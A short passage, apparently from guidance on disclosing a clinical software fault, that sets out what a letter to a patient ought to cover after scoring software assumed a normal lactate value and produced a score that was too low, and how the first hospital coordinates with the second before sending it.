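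In the June example, the letter to the patient should explain that the software assumed a normal lactate before anyone had the result, which made the score too low. It should describe what Dr A and Dr B did, say whether the patient needs further tests, and name a person at the first hospital who will answer questions. That person should speak to the second hospital before the letter goes out, so that the patient's current doctors do not learn of the fault from the patient.
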